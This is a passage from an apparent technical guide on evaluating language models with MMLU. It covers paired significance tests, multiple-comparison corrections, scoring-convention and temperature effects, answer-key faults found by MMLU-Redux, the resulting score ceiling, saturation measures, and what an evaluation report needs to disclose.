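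A paired test can detect a smaller gap when the two models differ on fewer questions. The table assumes that both models score about 88%.

| Questions only one model gets right (%) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest gap that passes (points) | Same, on 1,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 2.15 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 2.85 |

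The last row shows two models with unrelated errors, and its result matches that of the independent formula. Real models' errors nearly always overlap more than that, which is why Miller calls the improvement from pairing "free".

A gap that passes the test once may still be too small to detect reliably. If A is truly half a point better and the models differ on 6% of questions, a paired test on a fresh set of 14,042 questions would detect the difference only about two times in three. The true gap would have to be about 0.6 points for the test to detect it four times in five.

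Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes false winners more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, 15 tests at the 95% level would produce 0.75 false winners on average. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of pairs, which raises the threshold to 2.94 standard errors. A and B's half-point gap would then fall below the threshold even with pairing. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

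A paired test needs each model's result on every question. lm-evaluation-harness can save every response and its score, and *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for paired comparisons of evaluation results, but most developers publish only the total. Without the individual results, readers have to use the independent formula, which on the full test requires a gap of about three-quarters of a point at this level of accuracy.

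### What the error bar leaves out

These formulas don't account for the choice of convention. If an extraction rule misses answers in bold type, it misses them on every run and in every sample of questions. Adding questions reduces the sampling error but not this systematic error.

Biderman and colleagues scored Mistral-7B on MMLU by answer letter and by answer text. The two methods produced scores ten points apart, each with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Each margin is a reasonable estimate of how much the score would vary with new questions and the same method, but it is far smaller than the difference between methods. When two models are scored by different methods, the gap between their scores can therefore be statistically significant without showing that one model has more knowledge than the other.

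Random sampling of tokens can also change a score, both randomly and systematically. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) had models answer MMLU-Redux ten times at each of three temperatures. "Same answer" in the table means the model chose the same option in at least nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Questions with the same answer (%) |
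|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 59.0 | 0.4 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7 | 52.0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 42.8 | 0.6 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5 | 0.1 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5 | 0.1 | 94 |

The small base model's total barely changed between runs at the same temperature, even though many of its individual answers did. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered its score by 16 points but did not lower the larger chat model's. Repeated runs at one temperature can therefore give similar scores even when the score depends heavily on temperature.

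Miller recommends averaging several responses per question, or using the probability of the correct letter when the model answers immediately. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can shift its expected score.

### Errors in the answer key

*Are We Done with MMLU?* measured how many MMLU questions are faulty. Fourteen annotators checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject, 5,700 in total, to create MMLU-Redux. They looked for each question's original source and, if they couldn't find it, for evidence in textbooks, government websites and similar references. They then judged whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the answer key.

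| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU (%) | Example or possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 | the question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there |
| Unclear options | 0.44 | a copying error split one option into two |
| No correct option | 0.62 | someone dropped the right option when cutting five to four |
| Several correct options | 1.54 | two options are synonyms |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42 | the source gives B but MMLU gives C |

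An estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions, or about 910, contain errors, after weighting each subject by its size. Because annotators checked only a sample, the true figure could be about a percentage point higher or lower. They also had to make judgement calls. When three annotators checked the same questions, they agreed almost completely in formal logic but less well in virology and human sexuality.

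Virology had the most faults, in 57 of 100 questions, followed by logical fallacies (26), college chemistry (25), professional law (18) and human sexuality (17). Nine subjects had none. In 33 of the 57 faulty virology questions, the answer key was wrong. Professional law has a lower fault rate but is so large that it accounts for about 30% of all the estimated faults. Most of its faulty questions had several correct options, and many of its questions are based on American law but don't specify the jurisdiction.

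Removing faulty questions can change a subject score substantially. On virology, ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. The low original scores reflected errors in the answer key more than the models' ability.

The evidence that these faults change rankings is weaker. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology. But the "before" ranks apparently come from HELM's full leaderboard, since they go as low as 56th, while the "after" ranks cover only ten models. Among those ten, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. The "after" ranks are based on only 43 sound questions, and the first and last models were three correct answers apart.

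The answer key can't explain another of the paper's examples, in which GPT-4's score in human sexuality falls from 91% on all 131 questions to 43% on the 83 sound ones. A score of 91% on the full set means only about 12 wrong answers, but 43% on the sound questions would require 47, so the two scores must come from different responses or different processing. The study shows that faulty questions distort subject scores, but not that they change the ranking of models on MMLU as a whole.

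In professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The paper suggests that they may have memorised the answers during training. That is possible, but most of the faulty questions in these two subjects had several correct options, so a knowledgeable model could match the key without having seen it.

### A ceiling below 100%

A model can legitimately score above 93.5%, contrary to a common reading of the 6.49%, because it can match the key on a faulty question. A perfect expert who always picks a correct option if there is one would miss every question with a wrong key, but would match the key on a quarter of those with no correct option and half of those with two correct options. This expert would score about 97.3% if the unclear questions caused no trouble, and about 95.2% if the expert could only guess on them.

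The ceiling is therefore roughly 95% to 97%, though the error rate itself is somewhat uncertain. A score above it would suggest that the model had learned the answer key, including its mistakes. A model at 92% misses 8% of the questions, and under the same assumptions, faults in the test cause between a third and three-fifths of those misses. A one-point lead at that level may come from better guesses about what flawed questions were meant to ask.

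Evaluators can avoid much of the error from faulty questions by using only the 5,362 MMLU-Redux questions without a recorded fault. At 92% accuracy, this raises the sampling error from 0.23 points on the full test to about 0.37. MMLU-Redux doesn't cover 8,342 of MMLU's test questions, and leading models of 2024 couldn't find errors reliably enough to replace human annotators.

### Who still reports MMLU

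*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had reached 91.8% on MMLU by late 2024, which leaves newer systems little room to improve. Wang and colleagues note that leading models, when accessed through the API, often perform close to the ceiling on MMLU and the other general tests they used.

The leading developers have largely stopped publishing MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found none in August 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The Indian company Sarvam AI still reported 90.6% for its Sarvam-105B. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 81.7%, about ten points below Claude Opus 5's 91.6%, so the harder test showed a gap that MMLU scores close to the ceiling would have hidden. Agarwal and Jain caution that a missing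 score doesn't show whether the developer ran the test.

People usually call a test in this position saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. The paper's index compares the first and fifth best scores.

```
R                = (best score - fifth best score) / standard error of the difference
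saturation index = exp(-R²)
```

The index is close to 1 when the top five are nearly tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

The saturation index depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, which treats MMLU as if it had about 118 questions. If the best model scored 92% and the fifth 90%, the index would be 0.75, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of questions, it would be practically zero, because sampling error can't explain a two-point gap on 14,042 questions. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The larger standard error makes a rough allowance for differences in convention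 and mistakes in the answer key, but they didn't derive it from either.

MMLU is still useful for models further from the ceiling. Recent reports use it mainly in four areas.

- **Base models.** *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its base model 70.9%, against 62.1% to 74.2% for four others. The model is fourth of the five on MMLU but first on MMLU-Pro. Two of the models ahead of it on MMLU lead by only 0.2 and 0.9 points, too little to pass an unpaired test.
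- **Small models.** *SEPAL* (2026) uses the full test to evaluate a method for combining answers from small language models. Its base models include Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.
- **Compressed models.** Developers store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, then check what it has lost. Verma measured 76.9% for Qwen3-14B and 76.2% for a compressed version. That is a net loss of seven questions out of 1,000, too few to show any damage if the two versions differed on even 2% of questions.
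- **Translations.** Researchers use translated questions to compare a model's performance across languages, as Yeom and colleagues did in their study of self-evaluation.

### What a report has to state

Verma argues that an MMLU result applies to a specific combination of settings, not just to a model and a dataset. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation code or, failing that, the full prompts and a detailed description of the method. The table combines their recommendations with the conventions that can change a score. The sample entry is invented and describes model A from the start of this section.

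| Item | What to state | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version, numerical precision, reasoning level | ExampleLM 30B Chat, revision 4f2c91e, 16-bit, reasoning off |
| Questions | dataset version, selection and number | MMLU test set, revision 9d1b07a, all 14,042 questions |
| Template | full prompt, chat template and any system message | published prompt file, model's own chat template, no system message |
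| Solved examples | which ones, their order and their position | the five development questions per subject, in published order, as earlier chat turns |
| Scoring method | how the harness gets an answer, and the decoding settings | generate-and-extract, greedy decoding, one response per question |
| Extraction rule | exact patterns, choice of match and any fallback | last match of `Answer:\s*\(?([A-D])\b`, no fallback, 200 responses checked by hand |
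| Length limit | limit and number of responses that reached it | 64 tokens, reached by 28 responses (0.2%) |
| Missing answers | number and treatment | 42 (0.3%), counted as wrong |
| Averaging | micro-average or macro-average | micro-average (macro-average: 88.4%) |
| Software | harness, task and version, plus the program that runs the model | lm-evaluation-harness, commit 7c3e1aa, published task file, vLLM 0.11.0 |
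| Result | score, standard error and results for each question | 88.0% (12,357 right), standard error 0.27 points, results file published |

An entry like this lets a reader work out things that the score alone doesn't show. For example, the model would have scored at most 88.3% even if every missing answer had been right.

A report of an MMLU score needs to give version numbers as well as names. Volunteers changed how the harness behind Hugging Face's 2023 leaderboard scored MMLU without changing its name, and some scores moved by about ten points. Biderman and colleagues say that naming an lm-evaluation-harness task together with the version of the code has become a de facto reporting standard. This is the easiest way to meet most of the requirements, because the version fixes the prompt, the extraction rule and the averaging unless the evaluator changes them. Verma also proposes that software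 reject any record that identifies a model only as "main", because that name usually refers to the latest version in a repository, which can change.

The program that runs the model is the item most likely to be missing. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that ran language models locally. Only about 36% of those that released no code named the program. In the same study, one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five of these programs, with the same prompts, decoding settings and hardware.

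Full disclosure reveals differences in settings, but two scores are directly comparable only if the settings match. *SEPAL* treats a new run as comparable with its own results only when the model, the questions, the prompt and answer-reading rules, and the remaining configuration are all the same. Chat models complicate this because each has its own template. Verma distinguishes comparisons that give every model the same text from those that use each model's native template. Either can be fair, but they measure different things, so the report has to specify which one it uses.

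Some evaluators test a competitor's model differently to avoid disadvantaging it. *No Second Run* (2026) uses one default protocol for its base-model tests, including MMLU-Redux, but tries several for Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and reports the highest score on each benchmark. The stated reason is that this model follows instructions poorly, which makes its results unusually sensitive to the prompt. The exception is disclosed and works against the paper's own model. But the highest of several scores tends to be partly due to luck, so a small Gemma lead in that table would mean less than the same lead under a single protocol.

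Reproducing a known score before measuring a new model is a good way to check an evaluation setup. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) validated its evaluation code against published results before comparing base models by letter scoring with five examples. *OPEN-1B* (2026) fixed the version of its OLMES software and exactly reproduced the published 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B. That match is fairly weak evidence that the setup works, because 26.9% is close to chance and a faulty setup could easily produce a similar number. Reproducing the score of a model that does well on the test would be a much stronger check.
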